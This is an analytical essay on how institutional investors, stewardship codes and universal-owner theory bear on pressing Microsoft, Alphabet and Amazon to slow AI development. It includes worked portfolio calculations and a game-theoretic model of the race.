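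A group of mainly European asset managers, including Amundi and Fidelity International, has pressed the largest technology companies since 2022. It asks them to publish ethical principles for AI, show how they apply them, put the board in charge and assess the effects on human rights. Federated Hermes focuses on smaller software companies, partly because it gets better access to their management. This takes pressure off the companies that build the most capable models, though it may be a sensible use of a small team's time.

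Private talks sometimes succeed where a vote would probably have failed. The AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, withdrew proposals on AI transparency at Disney and Comcast in 2024 after reaching agreements with both companies, according to Makinde and Lee's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. But the federation had asked only for reports, which cost a company far less than delaying a model would.

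The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held six roundtables with 62 institutional investors and carried out 60 interviews for *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which examines what investors could do about AI and what support they needed. The investors came from 12 countries in Europe, North America and Asia. Most of those at the roundtables worked in stewardship teams that deal with listed companies, so the study mainly covers the kind of voting and engagement available at Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, and gives less coverage to investors in private laboratories. The researchers started from the view that people working on AI governance had paid little attention to investors, and they wanted to identify new initiatives and resources to help investors.

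Investors have described limits on their expertise, voting power and access to companies. Railpen admits that stewardship staff "will rarely be AI experts", although they know how good boards work and can compare what different companies tell them. Makinde and Lee, of the Canadian investor group SHARE, consider dual-class shares a major barrier at technology companies. Investors have also struggled to get a meeting with Alphabet.

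### The 2026 letter to Alphabet

In April 2026, 42 organisations and 14 individuals signed a letter asking Alphabet how it controls governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Zevin Asset Management, an American firm that had filed a proposal on the subject, wrote the letter. Reuters reported that the signatories together managed $1.15 trillion and wanted to meet Alphabet's managers, who had opposed the proposal.

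The investors were worried about Google's services to US immigration authorities, its operations in Saudi Arabia and Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. In 2025, Alphabet had removed explicit limits on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. The investors thought this made its contract terms more important, and asked whether Alphabet could step in or cancel a contract if a government misused its technology.

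A shareholder proposal published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, asks Alphabet for a report on whether gaps in its oversight of users' and customers' data could help governments carry out surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting. Alphabet answered that it already had "rigorous oversight" and that another report would duplicate existing ones. Boston Common, an asset manager that co-filed the proposal, complained that Alphabet had turned down repeated chances to talk.

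The group's members held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares when the company was worth roughly $4.4 trillion, according to *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 0.05% of the company. The rest of their $1.15 trillion was in other investments and gave them no votes at Alphabet, so the total overstates their power there.

NBIM's support brought the proposal far more attention. The fund's published explanation was that boards should account for the wider social consequences of their products, and that it supports reasonable requests for disclosure when a company's reporting falls short. The proposal won only 6% of the vote, or about 18% without counting Class B shares, such as the founders'.

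The campaign shows that a small group can get a very large investor to vote with it against a board. But its demands, like those of the human rights proposals at Microsoft, were about who uses the technology, not how quickly the company develops it.

### Norway's suspended exclusions

Norway's fund has also been able to exclude companies, which is a stronger sanction than voting. Under ethical guidelines dating from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics could recommend exclusion for reasons such as contributing to serious human rights abuses. Norges Bank made the final decision and sold the fund's shares in any company it excluded.

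In November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended new exclusions from the country's sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed the fund's ethical guidelines. The government feared that the rules could force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, because of their work for Israel. It argued that the fund needed to stay broadly invested in the world economy. Existing exclusions stayed in place, and the government expected the review to take about a year.

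Selling would have been a large step, since Microsoft was the fund's second-largest shareholding after the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Fouche and Adomaitis. A fund that follows the market can leave out a small weapons company without much effect on its returns, but leaving out all three hyperscalers could make its returns very different from the market's. Norway's concern therefore gave the biggest companies some protection from a rule meant to apply to all companies.

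After the suspension, the fund could press companies only through votes and private talks. A few weeks later, it supported the Microsoft proposal on countries with serious human rights concerns. It had supported a similar one in 2024, so this form of pressure was not new. It sided with Microsoft against the other human rights proposal. The next June, it supported the customer-data proposal at Alphabet.

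The old rules would have been ineffective against AI racing anyway, because they covered a list of serious wrongs that did not include building AI quickly. The Council could have acted if a company's AI had contributed to human rights abuses, but probably not if the company was only taking risks to keep up with a rival.

### Split teams and votes for clients

The largest asset managers no longer vote all their shares in one way. BlackRock now has separate stewardship teams for its index funds and its active funds. Vanguard has divided its investment business into two firms, each with its own stewardship team. State Street offers a separate voting service for clients who want more attention to sustainability. In principle, one part of a manager could now support an AI proposal while another opposes it. A company would then have to persuade more teams, but each team would control fewer votes.

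The Big Three also let some clients choose how their shares are voted. According to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), an investor usually picks a ready-made policy from a short list, which might include a standard policy, one focused on environmental and social issues, and one based on religious values. Proxy advisers write most of these policies. The manager applies the chosen policy at every company, so the investor doesn't vote on individual proposals.

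Very few savers have taken up the offer, with only 2% of eligible investors joining Vanguard's pilot. If savers' chosen policies directed 2% of the votes on all Vanguard's Amazon shares, that would be about 0.14% of the votes at Amazon. Large institutions seem more interested, since BlackRock's clients appear to have kept the votes on about a tenth of its Amazon shares by the end of 2023. A pension fund has staff who can compare voting policies, while a saver with a few hundred dollars in Amazon would gain almost nothing by reading them.

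Choosing a voting policy also does little for a saver who is worried about an AI race. Each policy covers many issues, so a saver who wants more attention to AI safety may also have to accept the policy's positions on pay, climate and religion. And a saver who chooses a policy of voting for every AI proposal still can't back a slower race until someone files a proposal asking for one.

JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have replaced proxy advisers with internal AI systems, according to Majority Action. The group warns that a system trained on past votes and the finances of individual companies may handle economy-wide risks badly. A system trained on the Big Three's votes on AI proposals would probably vote against future ones too.

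Fulay and colleagues suggest training AI models on the views of individual savers and letting the models vote on their behalf. The fund could then split its votes in proportion to how much each saver has invested. They also discuss an assembly of about 150 randomly chosen investors who would hear from experts and write guidelines for the fund manager. An assembly could consider whether savers would accept lower returns from Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in exchange for slower AI development, a choice that no existing voting menu offers.

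## What stewardship codes require of investors

Many of the investors that voted against AI proposals have signed a stewardship code, a set of principles on how investors should manage other people's money and use the rights that come with it, such as voting. By signing, they publicly promised to be responsible owners. If these codes required investors to act on the dangers of an AI race, a signatory that did nothing would be breaking its word and would be easier to blame.

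Britain published the first national code in 2010, following Sir David Walker's review of the governance of British banks after the financial crisis. By the time Britain revised its code for 2020, there were 22 codes worldwide, according to FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing.

### Who signs the UK code

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and sets corporate governance standards, runs the UK Stewardship Code. In July 2026 the code had 290 signatories: 197 asset managers, 74 asset owners and 19 service providers (FRC, *Latest UK Stewardship Code signatories confirmed during transition to the 2026 Code*, 2026). Six months earlier, its 291 signatories together managed £57.3 trillion (FRC, *Latest signatories announced ahead of transition to UK Stewardship Code 2026*, 2026).

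The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code signatory list at 9/7/2026* (2026) includes BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard's British company, Railpen, Legal & General, Aberdeen and Allianz Global Investors. ISS and Glass Lewis have signed as service providers. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, is not on the list.

Most codes use "comply or explain", which lets an investor depart from a principle if it gives a reason. Since 2020, the UK code has used the stricter "apply and explain", which requires signatories to follow the principles and describe how they did so. LCP, a firm of pension consultants, pointed out that they can no longer depart from a principle by giving a reason. The 2026 version is a little looser because some principles apply only to investors that do the relevant work. For instance, a small pension fund that leaves all its voting to a manager doesn't have to report on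 voting. But every asset manager and asset owner must report on systemic risk.

### What happens to a signatory that does little

The FRC judges signatories by the reports they send it each year and can refuse weak ones. In 2021 it accepted 125 of 189 applications, according to IR Impact's *FRC publishes signatories to new UK Stewardship Code* (2021). But 2026 is a transition year for existing signatories. Any that submit a report will stay on the list, and the FRC will privately contact those whose reports would normally have failed, according to its *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Factsheet*.

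The FRC doesn't fine signatories under the code, so its strongest sanction is to remove them. An asset manager could still lose some business if removed, since investors told the FRC that being a signatory was commercially sensitive. Otherwise, the code relies on clients to read the reports and move their money away from poor stewards. In *Plus Ça Change, Plus c'est la Même Chose*, Savva doubts that this "market for stewardship" will reliably find and punish weak stewardship. A pension fund choosing between two index managers can compare their fees in seconds, but would need to read two long reports to compare their stewardship.

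The code is voluntary, but some related rules are binding. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires asset managers to state whether they comply with the code and, if they don't, what they do instead. Pension funds with 100 or more members must publish their policies on voting and engagement, according to the FRC's *About the UK Stewardship Code 2020*. Like the code, these rules mainly concern disclosure, so an investor could comply by publishing a policy of supporting the board at nearly every meeting.

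### The new definition of stewardship

The UK's 2020 stewardship code defined stewardship as managing money responsibly so that clients and savers gained over the long run, "leading to sustainable benefits for the economy, the environment and society". The FRC's *UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) drops that phrase and defines stewardship as investing and overseeing money responsibly to create "long-term sustainable value for clients and beneficiaries". The text below the definition adds that investors take account of long-term risks, "having regard to the economy, the environment and society, upon which beneficiaries' interests depend".

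The FRC made the change because some investors thought the old wording obliged every signatory to show that it had benefited society. According to the FRC's *Feedback statement* (2025), this was never the intended meaning, and signatories were free to set their own investment objectives. The first draft moved further from the old wording than the final code does, saying only that good stewardship "may lead to wider benefits". After 182 written responses, the FRC replaced this with wording based on section 172 of the Companies Act, which requires British directors to consider their company's effect on the community and the environment.

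Some finance professionals saw the new definition of stewardship as weaker than the one in the 2020 code, according to Portfolio Adviser's *FRC updates Stewardship Code and adopts amended definition*. The Chartered Governance Institute welcomed the final wording because it aligns investors' duties with directors'. Linklaters' *FRC issues new streamlined Stewardship Code 2026* stresses that shareholders can now decide for themselves what long-term sustainable value means.

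Savva makes a more fundamental criticism, that the definition treats all savers as if they wanted the same thing, when someone about to retire may prefer profits now even at a cost to younger members of the same fund. In an AI race, the retiree might collect most of the gains, while the damage could come at any time in a 25-year-old's next forty years. Savva also worries that investors will deal with harm to outsiders only when doing so is profitable, and that the wording could make giving up some return for a wider benefit look improper, even if clients want that.

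The change affects which arguments an investor worried about AI can use. Under the 2020 wording, it could cite the public's safety as part of the purpose of stewardship. Now it needs to show that an AI disaster would hurt its own savers. That isn't difficult if the disaster is severe enough to damage most of the companies in a pension. It is much harder for harms that fall mainly on people who own no shares, such as artists whose work companies use without permission.

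### What the UK code requires on systemic risk

Principle 2 of the code requires signatories to "identify and respond to market-wide and systemic risks". The FRC describes these as risks that investors cannot reduce by spreading their money across more companies. The June 2025 draft of its optional guidance distinguishes market-wide (or systematic) risks, which affect many industries at once, from systemic risks, which threaten the financial system itself and can spread to the rest of the economy, as in 2008.

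A dangerous AI race is mainly a systematic risk in this sense, because the harm could reach every industry without starting in the banks. It could also become systemic, for example if an AI system attacked payment networks or if lenders financed too many data centres that never earned back their cost.

The code doesn't mention AI, but the draft *UK Stewardship Code 2026 Guidance* (2025) lists "artificial intelligence and cyber security" among its examples of market-wide risks. The FRC amended the guidance before finalising it in October 2025 and described it as optional and not prescriptive. A signatory can therefore leave AI out of its report without breaching the code.

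Under Principle 2, a signatory should report four things:

- the main market-wide and systemic risks it has identified and how they relate to its investments;
- what it has done to influence policy or industry standards;
- how it has raised the risks with companies, "as applicable";
- how and why it increased the pressure, if it did so.

The 2020 code had separate principles on working with other investors and on increasing pressure when talks fail (escalation). The FRC has moved both into the reporting instructions for other principles. It said both are important tools but shouldn't be goals in themselves, and that not every signatory will have the chance to use them every year. Some respondents feared that the change would lead investors to take them less seriously. The FRC also decided against a separate principle requiring proxy advisers to report on systemic risk, although its guidance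 suggests they discuss it. ISS and Glass Lewis can therefore recommend votes on AI proposals without having to explain to the FRC how they considered risks to the whole market.

Principle 4, on voting, requires signatories to link to their voting records, disclose what proportion of their shares they voted and give reasons for some of their votes. It never requires them to vote against the board.

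### How other codes compare

Japan's Financial Services Agency revised its stewardship code in June 2025. Under the code, investors should raise the long-term value of Japanese companies through dialogue, taking sustainability into account. The revision puts more emphasis on investors approaching companies together, and says investors should tell a company how many of its shares they hold if the company asks.

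The EU's second Shareholder Rights Directive, adopted in 2017, is a law, though a mild one. Asset managers, insurers and pension funds must either publish an engagement policy and report each year on how they carried it out, including their most significant votes, or publish a clear reason for not doing so. Savva points out that British law still contains rules based on the directive.

The Investor Stewardship Group, whose founders included BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, published voluntary US principles for investors in 2017. Most of them concern accountability to clients, conflicts of interest and responsibility for votes. One of the group's separate principles for companies is that shareholders' votes should be proportional to their economic interest, and Alphabet's ten-vote shares conflict with that principle.

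The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) apply worldwide. Signatories commit to considering environmental, social and governance issues when they invest, being active owners, working together and reporting on their progress. PRI calls the six principles "voluntary and aspirational" and a "menu of possible actions".

| Code | Binding? | Systemic risk named? | AI named? | Collective action encouraged? |
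|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Stewardship Code 2026 | Voluntary, apply and explain | Yes | Only in the draft of the optional guidance | Yes, as one option |
| Japan's code, 2025 revision | Voluntary, comply or explain | No | No | Yes, more than before |
| EU Shareholder Rights Directive | Law, but comply or explain | No | No | Investors must describe how they cooperate |
| Investor Stewardship Group (US) | Voluntary | No | No | Only to promote the group's own principles |
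| Principles for Responsible Investment | Voluntary, with required reporting | Not in the six principles | Not in the six principles | Yes |

PRI has begun to treat AI as more than a problem for individual companies. In an article, Sparwasser Soroka and Abrams, who work there, describe AI governance as a "system-level" issue and want investors to help governments regulate it, though the article places no new duty on signatories. They noticed that investors were largely absent from the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. At a PRI event in London, 66% of attendees polled thought AI's potential downside over the next five years was at least as large as that of climate change. Those attendees don't represent investors in general, but the result suggests that many people who take an interest in stewardship already see AI as a risk to the whole market.

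### An investor that believes the race is dangerous

Suppose a British asset manager owns 0.5% of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon for its pension clients. It has concluded that the AI race is a risk to the whole economy. It votes with management on everything and publishes its reason, which is that the boards know more about AI than it does.

**UK code.** The manager has published its votes and explained some of them, which would probably satisfy the principle on voting. Principle 2 requires more, because a manager that lists the AI race as a major risk also has to respond to it. A small response could be enough. The manager could meet Microsoft once to ask about safety testing, or answer a government consultation on AI, and then report that it had made little progress. The FRC's guidance explicitly allows for unsuccessful work, provided the signatory is open about it. The manager could also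 escalate by writing jointly with other investors, voting against directors or filing a proposal, which the draft guidance lists as options but does not require.

The manager could also take the easier option of leaving AI out, because signatories choose which risks to report. It could write about climate change instead, and the FRC could accept the report even if the manager's staff privately thought the AI race was more dangerous. The code therefore requires more of an investor that discloses its concerns about AI than of one that doesn't mention them.

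Japan's stewardship code is aimed at holdings in Japanese listed companies, so it would require nothing of an asset manager for its shares in Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon. It would matter more for a stake in SoftBank, a Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors. An asset manager with that stake should discuss SoftBank's long-term value with its management and consider joining other investors to do so. It could still vote with management if it published its votes and explained the important ones.

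The EU directive covers shares traded on regulated markets in the EU, but Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon have their main listings in New York. National rules can cover more, and many managers use one policy worldwide. Even then, a manager would only need to publish its policy and explain its most significant votes. A manager that supported the boards could comply by giving its reason.

Under the US principles, the manager would need to take responsibility for its votes and explain how it judges corporate governance. It could vote with management, but supporting Alphabet's share structure would contradict their principle on equal votes. These requirements would be the same even if the manager believed that AI threatens the whole economy.

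Under the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the manager ought to be an active owner and could join other investors in pressing the companies. Since the principles offer possible actions rather than requirements, voting with management and reporting some talks about AI would probably be acceptable. Doing nothing about a risk it considered grave would be hard to reconcile with the commitment to active ownership, but the six principles don't specify how much action is enough.

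The British and Japanese codes also encourage investors to cooperate, which the American rules on joint holders make riskier at all three companies.

### Whether codes change what investors do

There is little evidence that codes change investors' conduct. Sir John Kingman's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018), which the British government commissioned, found that the UK code was not effective in practice. Kingman said that the government should seriously consider abolishing the code if it kept producing boilerplate reports. The FRC responded with the 2020 code, which shifted the emphasis from policies to results.

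The FRC later commissioned researchers to interview signatories about the 2020 code, and published the results in *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on Practice and Reporting* (2022). Most of the investors reported larger stewardship teams and better engagement. This is some evidence that the code had an effect, but the investors were describing their own work in research the regulator paid for. Stewardship teams were also growing for other reasons, including clients' interest in climate change.

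Savva studied signatories' reports and often found it hard to tell whether an investor had put its policies into practice or what had resulted. Sometimes a pension fund and its manager both reported the same talks with a company, so adding up the reports can overstate how much stewardship took place.

Voting records are better evidence because they show what investors did. *The Impact of Japan's Stewardship Code on Shareholder Voting* (Tsukioka, 2020) linked the introduction of Japan's code in 2014 to more opposition to management. The code's effect is hard to isolate because Japan introduced a corporate governance code a year later and ISS began recommending votes against the leaders of companies with persistently low profits.

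Signing the UK code seems to make little difference to how investors vote on AI. The 2026 list of signatories includes Allianz Global Investors, which backed every AI proposal in Stewart and Meng's comparison, as well as Vanguard and State Street, which backed none. NBIM isn't on the list, but it announces its votes early and explains its opposition to boards, which is more than the code requires. The code may still have led some signatories to ask tougher questions in private, which this comparison wouldn't show.

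The FRC's choice of examples shows that an investor can report well without restraining a company. *Preparing for the UK Stewardship Code 2026* (2025) reproduces part of Vanguard's report to show other signatories how to explain their investment approach. The passage clearly explains how an index manager works. To choose it, the FRC did not have to consider whether Vanguard should have supported any of the AI proposals.

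About 70% of signatories shortened their first reports under the 2026 code, by an average of 20%. This could improve stewardship if it leaves staff more time to talk to companies, but the FRC hasn't yet shown that it does.

### Whether breaking a code is evidence of fault

British law already uses one code of conduct as evidence of fault. A driver who breaks the Highway Code doesn't automatically commit an offence, but a court can take the breach into account when it decides who caused an accident. This works because many of the Code's rules are specific, such as the rule to stop at a red light, and a driver who breaks one has usually put other people at risk.

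The UK Stewardship Code has no similar legal status and is far less specific. An investor would most likely breach it by submitting a poor report, which is little evidence of whether the investor made the AI race worse. A false report would be more serious. A manager that falsely claimed to have pressed Alphabet on safety would have deceived its clients, who might have moved their money had they known. That would wrong the clients, but someone harmed by Google's AI would still need a separate argument for blaming the manager.

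It would also be unfair to treat signing a code as the source of an investor's responsibility. NBIM owns the same kind of stake whether it signs or not, and if only signatories could be at fault, investors could avoid blame by signing nothing. Keeping to the code isn't much of a defence either, because the manager in the example above could keep to it while supporting every board.

The reports are more useful as evidence of what investors knew. A signatory's governing body must approve the report, and the signatory's chair, chief executive or chief investment officer must sign it. If an investor lists AI among its main market-wide risks and then supports the boards of all three companies without question, its leaders can't later claim they didn't know about the danger.

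## Why an owner of the whole market might want a slower race

Stewardship codes let investors choose which risks to act on. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Even if it cares only about those returns, it may have reason to act on the risks of the AI race, because the race could damage the other companies it holds. The strength of that reason depends mainly on how much of its portfolio is in the racing companies and on whether the race helps or harms the rest.

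### Where the idea came from

Hansen and Lott (1996) argued in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* that diversified shareholders don't want a company to maximise the value of its own shares, the usual textbook goal, when its actions affect the value of other companies they own. Suppose a factory saves $5 million by dumping waste in a river, which costs a fishery downstream $8 million. Someone who owns only the factory wants it to keep dumping, but someone who owns 1% of both companies gains $50,000 and loses $80,000, so they want it to stop. The fishery's loss is a portfolio externality, a cost that one company imposes on other companies held by the same investor. The argument also applies to ordinary competition, since a company that takes a rival's customers reduces the rival's value.

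In the same year, Robert Monks and Nell Minow applied similar reasoning to pension funds in *Watching the Watchers*. They argued that a pension fund could care about pollution and retraining, while the owner of a single company would see these as expenses that put the company at a disadvantage. In *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), James Hawley and Andrew Williams saw a growing role for universal owners in public policy.

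Diversified investors' returns depend heavily on the overall market. ICCR (2025), which wants asset managers to do more about risks to the whole economy, attributes 75% to 94% of the variation in active managers' returns to the overall market. For an index fund, the figure is close to 100%. Railpen calls itself a universal owner because pension funds can't escape economy-wide risks by diversifying.

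*Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) turned the idea into a test. An owner should press a company to stop causing harm if the owner's share of the cost is smaller than its share of the benefit to the whole portfolio. In the paper's example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fall by 20%. BlackRock loses $6.3 billion on the two companies. But it would avoid an estimated $9.7 billion of damage to its portfolio over a century, based on a standard model of climate economics and discounting future losses at 7% a year.

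Condon calls this an oversimplification. Its weakest point is that other oil producers might pump more. If the avoided damage shrinks in proportion to how much of the cut they replace, BlackRock loses money once they replace more than about 35% of it. An owner that slowed Google, Microsoft and Amazon would have the same problem if OpenAI or a Chinese company took their place.

### Gordon's narrower version

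In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2022) thinks claims about universal owners are overstated, because savers have interests apart from their portfolios, many people own few shares or none, and much of the economy is privately held. He also doubts that governments would ever give up power to asset managers.

Gordon therefore limits the argument to systematic, or market-wide, risk. If Burger King improves its restaurants and takes customers from McDonald's, an index fund that owns both gains little. But if a large bank fails and credit becomes scarce, the fund loses on almost everything it owns. He names climate change and financial instability as risks that investors should try to reduce, and more tentatively adds social instability.

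This requires much less of owners than correcting every social harm. Gordon discusses research on DuPont, which knowingly chose a cheap, polluting way to make Teflon although preventing the pollution would have cost far less than the damage to people's health. He argues that shareholders may legally insist that a company avoid such harm. But pollution around a factory barely affects a portfolio of thousands of companies, so most owners would need an ethical reason to object. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) allow for such reasons, because they want companies and fund managers to follow investors' preferences, including any concern for other people. Gordon's argument works even if investors care only about money.

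Gordon also differs from Condon in what the owner gains. Condon's example raises the portfolio's expected return, while Gordon wants to make returns less risky and accepts that this may reduce them. A common formula for an investor's welfare is

expected return − (A/2) × σ²

where A is the investor's dislike of risk and σ the portfolio's yearly volatility. Suppose A is 3 and an AI race raises the market's volatility from 16% to 18%. The investor would need about 1 percentage point of extra return every year to be as well off as before. An owner could therefore prefer a slower race even if it expected the faster one to make slightly more money.

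In one respect, AI fits Gordon's argument better than climate change does. The case for pressing any one oil company is indirect, because no single oil company can cause a climate shock. If one company could cause widespread damage by releasing a dangerous AI system, it would be more like a bank, which can set off a financial crisis on its own, as Lehman Brothers did in 2008.

### How much damage would outweigh the gains

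Let w be the racing companies' share of the portfolio and g the percentage by which racing raises their value. The owner gains wg from them. If the rest of the portfolio falls by d, the owner loses (1 − w)d, so it loses overall when

d > wg/(1 − w)

If racing companies make up 20% of a portfolio and gain 10%, the owner is worse off once its other holdings fall by more than 2.5%. If racing companies make up 35%, the other holdings have to fall by more than 5.4%. An index owner therefore has less reason to want restraint when more of the index is in racing companies.

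The table applies the formula to the S&P 500 in November 2026. The first two weights come from the holdings of a ProShares fund that leaves out health-care companies, adjusted for health care's 9.17% weight in the index, which is from *S&P 500 Companies By Sector*. The other two come from finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026).

| Companies that gain | Share of index | Fall in the rest that cancels a 10% gain | Fall that cancels a 30% gain |
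|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon | about 15% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| The same three and Nvidia | about 21% | 2.7% | 8.0% |
| The same four, Apple and Meta | 30.8% | 4.5% | 13.4% |
| Ten largest companies | 39% | 6.4% | 19.2% |

Nvidia belongs in the calculation because it sells chips to the competing companies and profits whichever one wins. The last row is an upper limit, since some of the ten largest companies have little to do with building AI.

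The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up almost 40% of the index in mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone make up a record 21%, compared with 13.4% for the three giants of the mid-1980s, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*.

Most pension funds are less concentrated than the S&P 500, because they also own bonds, property and foreign shares. A fund with half its money in the index and no other hyperscaler shares has about 7.5% of its portfolio in the hyperscalers. A 0.8% fall in everything else it owns would cancel a 10% gain in those shares. A pension fund therefore has more reason to want restraint than a saver who owns only an S&P 500 fund.

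The hardest number to estimate is g, the gain from racing compared with developing AI more slowly. This gain may be far smaller than the total value of AI to these companies, and it could be negative if they spend heavily to cancel out each other's advantages.

### The case that speed makes the whole portfolio richer

The race might help other companies, although the formula assumes that it harms them. If AI makes banks, hospitals and manufacturers more productive, most of the benefit to a diversified owner could come from those businesses. If the hyperscalers make up 15% of the index, a 10% rise in their value adds 1.5% to the portfolio, while a 5% rise in all the other companies adds 4.25%.

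Owners have already gained a great deal from the AI boom. In the first ten months of 2025, technology shares in the S&P 500 rose 39.3% and the whole index rose 16.3%, according to S&P Global (2025). A record 769,000 people had more than $1 million in a Fidelity workplace retirement account in June 2026, according to UA.News' *Ten stocks account for 39% of S&P 500 capitalization*. Even Railpen, in a report on the dangers of AI, describes "substantial opportunities" and is looking for long-term investments in AI.

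These figures are better evidence that AI enriches its suppliers than that it enriches everyone else. Technology shares surged in 2025, but 200 of the index's shares fell, by an average of 15%. The productivity gains may take longer to arrive, because companies need time to reorganise their work around a new technology.

A slower race would delay many of these gains rather than eliminate them. Suppose AI will eventually make the whole portfolio worth 20% more. At Condon's discount rate of 7%, a two-year delay reduces the present value of that gain by about an eighth, or 2.5% of the portfolio. The delay would be worth it if it prevented expected losses of more than 2.5% of the portfolio. If the owner expected AI to double the portfolio's value, the same delay would cost almost 13% of the portfolio, so it would have to prevent much larger expected losses.

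Faster AI development could also reduce some risks to the whole market, for example by helping researchers develop clean energy or vaccines sooner. A slower race would delay those benefits, so even an owner that thinks AI is dangerous has reason to want one only if it believes the extra time would make AI safer. Companies might use that time to test their systems, for example, or governments might use it to write rules.

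### Which harms a portfolio would register

Harm affects a portfolio's value only if it changes what companies earn or how risky investors think those companies are. Some of the worst harms to people have little effect on either.

**A crash after overbuilding** would show up most clearly in the owner's returns. The racing companies would lose money themselves, so the owner would have no gain to weigh against the damage. If the hyperscalers lost half their value, an S&P 500 fund would lose about 7.5% even if no other share fell. The index's concentration in these companies makes this risk worse, although it also gives the owner less reason to worry about harm to the rest of the portfolio.

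The crash would do much more damage if lenders had financed many of the data centres and then stopped lending to everyone else. Between October 2007 and March 2009, the S&P 500 fell by 57% after banks had taken similar risks to keep up with each other. The head of Citigroup explained in 2007 that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." Gordon argues that a diversified owner should have wanted the banks to take less risk, even though each bank could earn more by continuing to take it.

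**Cyberattacks** would noticeably hurt an owner of the whole market if they spread widely. When criminals attack one retailer, its customers can shop at another, and the owner of both loses little. An attack on a payment network or a major cloud provider could halt thousands of companies at the same time. Thakar, in *The next systemic risk*, warns that AI helps attackers write more convincing messages and automate hacking, while companies are using AI in more systems that attackers could disrupt. But AI can also help defenders, so a faster race makes the portfolio less safe only if attackers benefit more or sooner than defenders do.

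AI trading systems could cause a different kind of shock. If many of them learned from similar data, they might all sell at once. Stock exchanges already pause trading when prices fall too quickly, which should limit the damage from a brief panic.

**Job losses** could raise the value of the portfolio. If companies replace workers with cheaper software and keep their customers, profits rise. Shareholders would lose only if unemployed people bought much less or public anger led to taxes and rules that reduced profits across the market. Gordon calls social instability a risk, meaning this kind of backlash, and suggests that a fund could support managers who resist layoffs.

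The value of a portfolio is a poor guide to savers' interests in the AI race. Someone who earns $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in an index fund gains $10,000 if the market rises by 10%. If AI then takes their job, they lose that much in wages in less than three months. A fund manager looking only at the value of the fund would think the saver was better off.

A human catastrophe could destroy the entire portfolio. If racing raises the hyperscalers' value by 10%, it adds 1.5% to an S&P 500 fund. A purely financial owner would refuse that gain if racing raised the probability of losing everything by more than about 1.5 percentage points. That threshold counts a saver's death as no worse than the loss of their savings. For a crash as severe as the one in 2007–09, the threshold is about 2.6 points, or higher for an owner that can wait for prices to recover.

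Suppose racing raises the probability of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected financial loss is 0.1% of the portfolio, so the owner still gains about 1.4%. But in a world of about 8 billion people, the same increase means roughly 8 million expected deaths. Share prices would also give little warning, because an investor who correctly bet on extinction could never collect.

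Other harms, such as surveillance or the unpaid use of artists' work, may hardly affect a portfolio's returns, and some raise profits. Even for climate change, which has clear economic costs, a portfolio's losses can be far smaller than society's. ECGI, a European institute for corporate governance research, reports that Condon put BlackRock's exposure to climate losses at about $8.2 billion, while the climate damage from its investments could exceed $900 billion.

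She also warned that the usual climate model leaves out tipping points and so underestimates disasters. Investors don't have even a flawed standard model for AI, so any estimate of the damage to a portfolio depends heavily on how likely whoever makes it thinks a disaster is.

### The race as a game

The owner may have a reason to slow the race even if the race does no harm to the rest of its portfolio. The table shows two hypothetical companies that must each decide whether to race or hold back. Each cell lists company A's profit first and company B's second. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the usual worry about a race.

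| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A races** | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

Company A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, racing earns A 14 instead of 10. If B races, racing earns A 6 instead of 4. The same is true for B, so both race and each earns 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

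An investor with equal stakes in both companies cares about the total, which is 20 if both hold back, 18 if only one races and 12 if both race. It wants both to hold back, while a shareholder of A alone wants A to race. A common owner could therefore ask both companies to slow down without asking its clients to give up any money.

But the companies' managers decide, so the result depends on how much they care about a rival's profit. Suppose each manager values a dollar of the rival's profit at λ dollars of their own company's. If the rival holds back, doing the same is worth 10 + 10λ to the manager, while racing is worth 14 + 4λ. Joint restraint is stable when 10 + 10λ is at least 14 + 4λ, which means λ must be at least 2/3.

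A smaller λ can still change the result. Once λ is above 1/4, a manager facing a rival that races prefers to hold back, because joining in would hurt the rival more than it helped their own company. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the stable result is that one company races and the other doesn't. The owner then gets 18 of a possible 20, but the public may be no safer if the company that races still releases a dangerous system.

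Shared ownership might produce a high λ under generous assumptions. Suppose managers weigh shareholders' interests by their votes, all institutions own the same percentage of each rival, and other shareholders own only one company. Then λ equals the institutions' share of the votes. Institutions hold 71% of Microsoft and 68% of Amazon, which is just enough for joint restraint. At Alphabet, the founders have most of the votes, so λ would be below 1/2 and Alphabet would race against a rival that held back.

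In practice λ is probably much lower, because each company pays its executives mostly in its own stock. Pichai's rank-based award may even make λ slightly negative at Alphabet.

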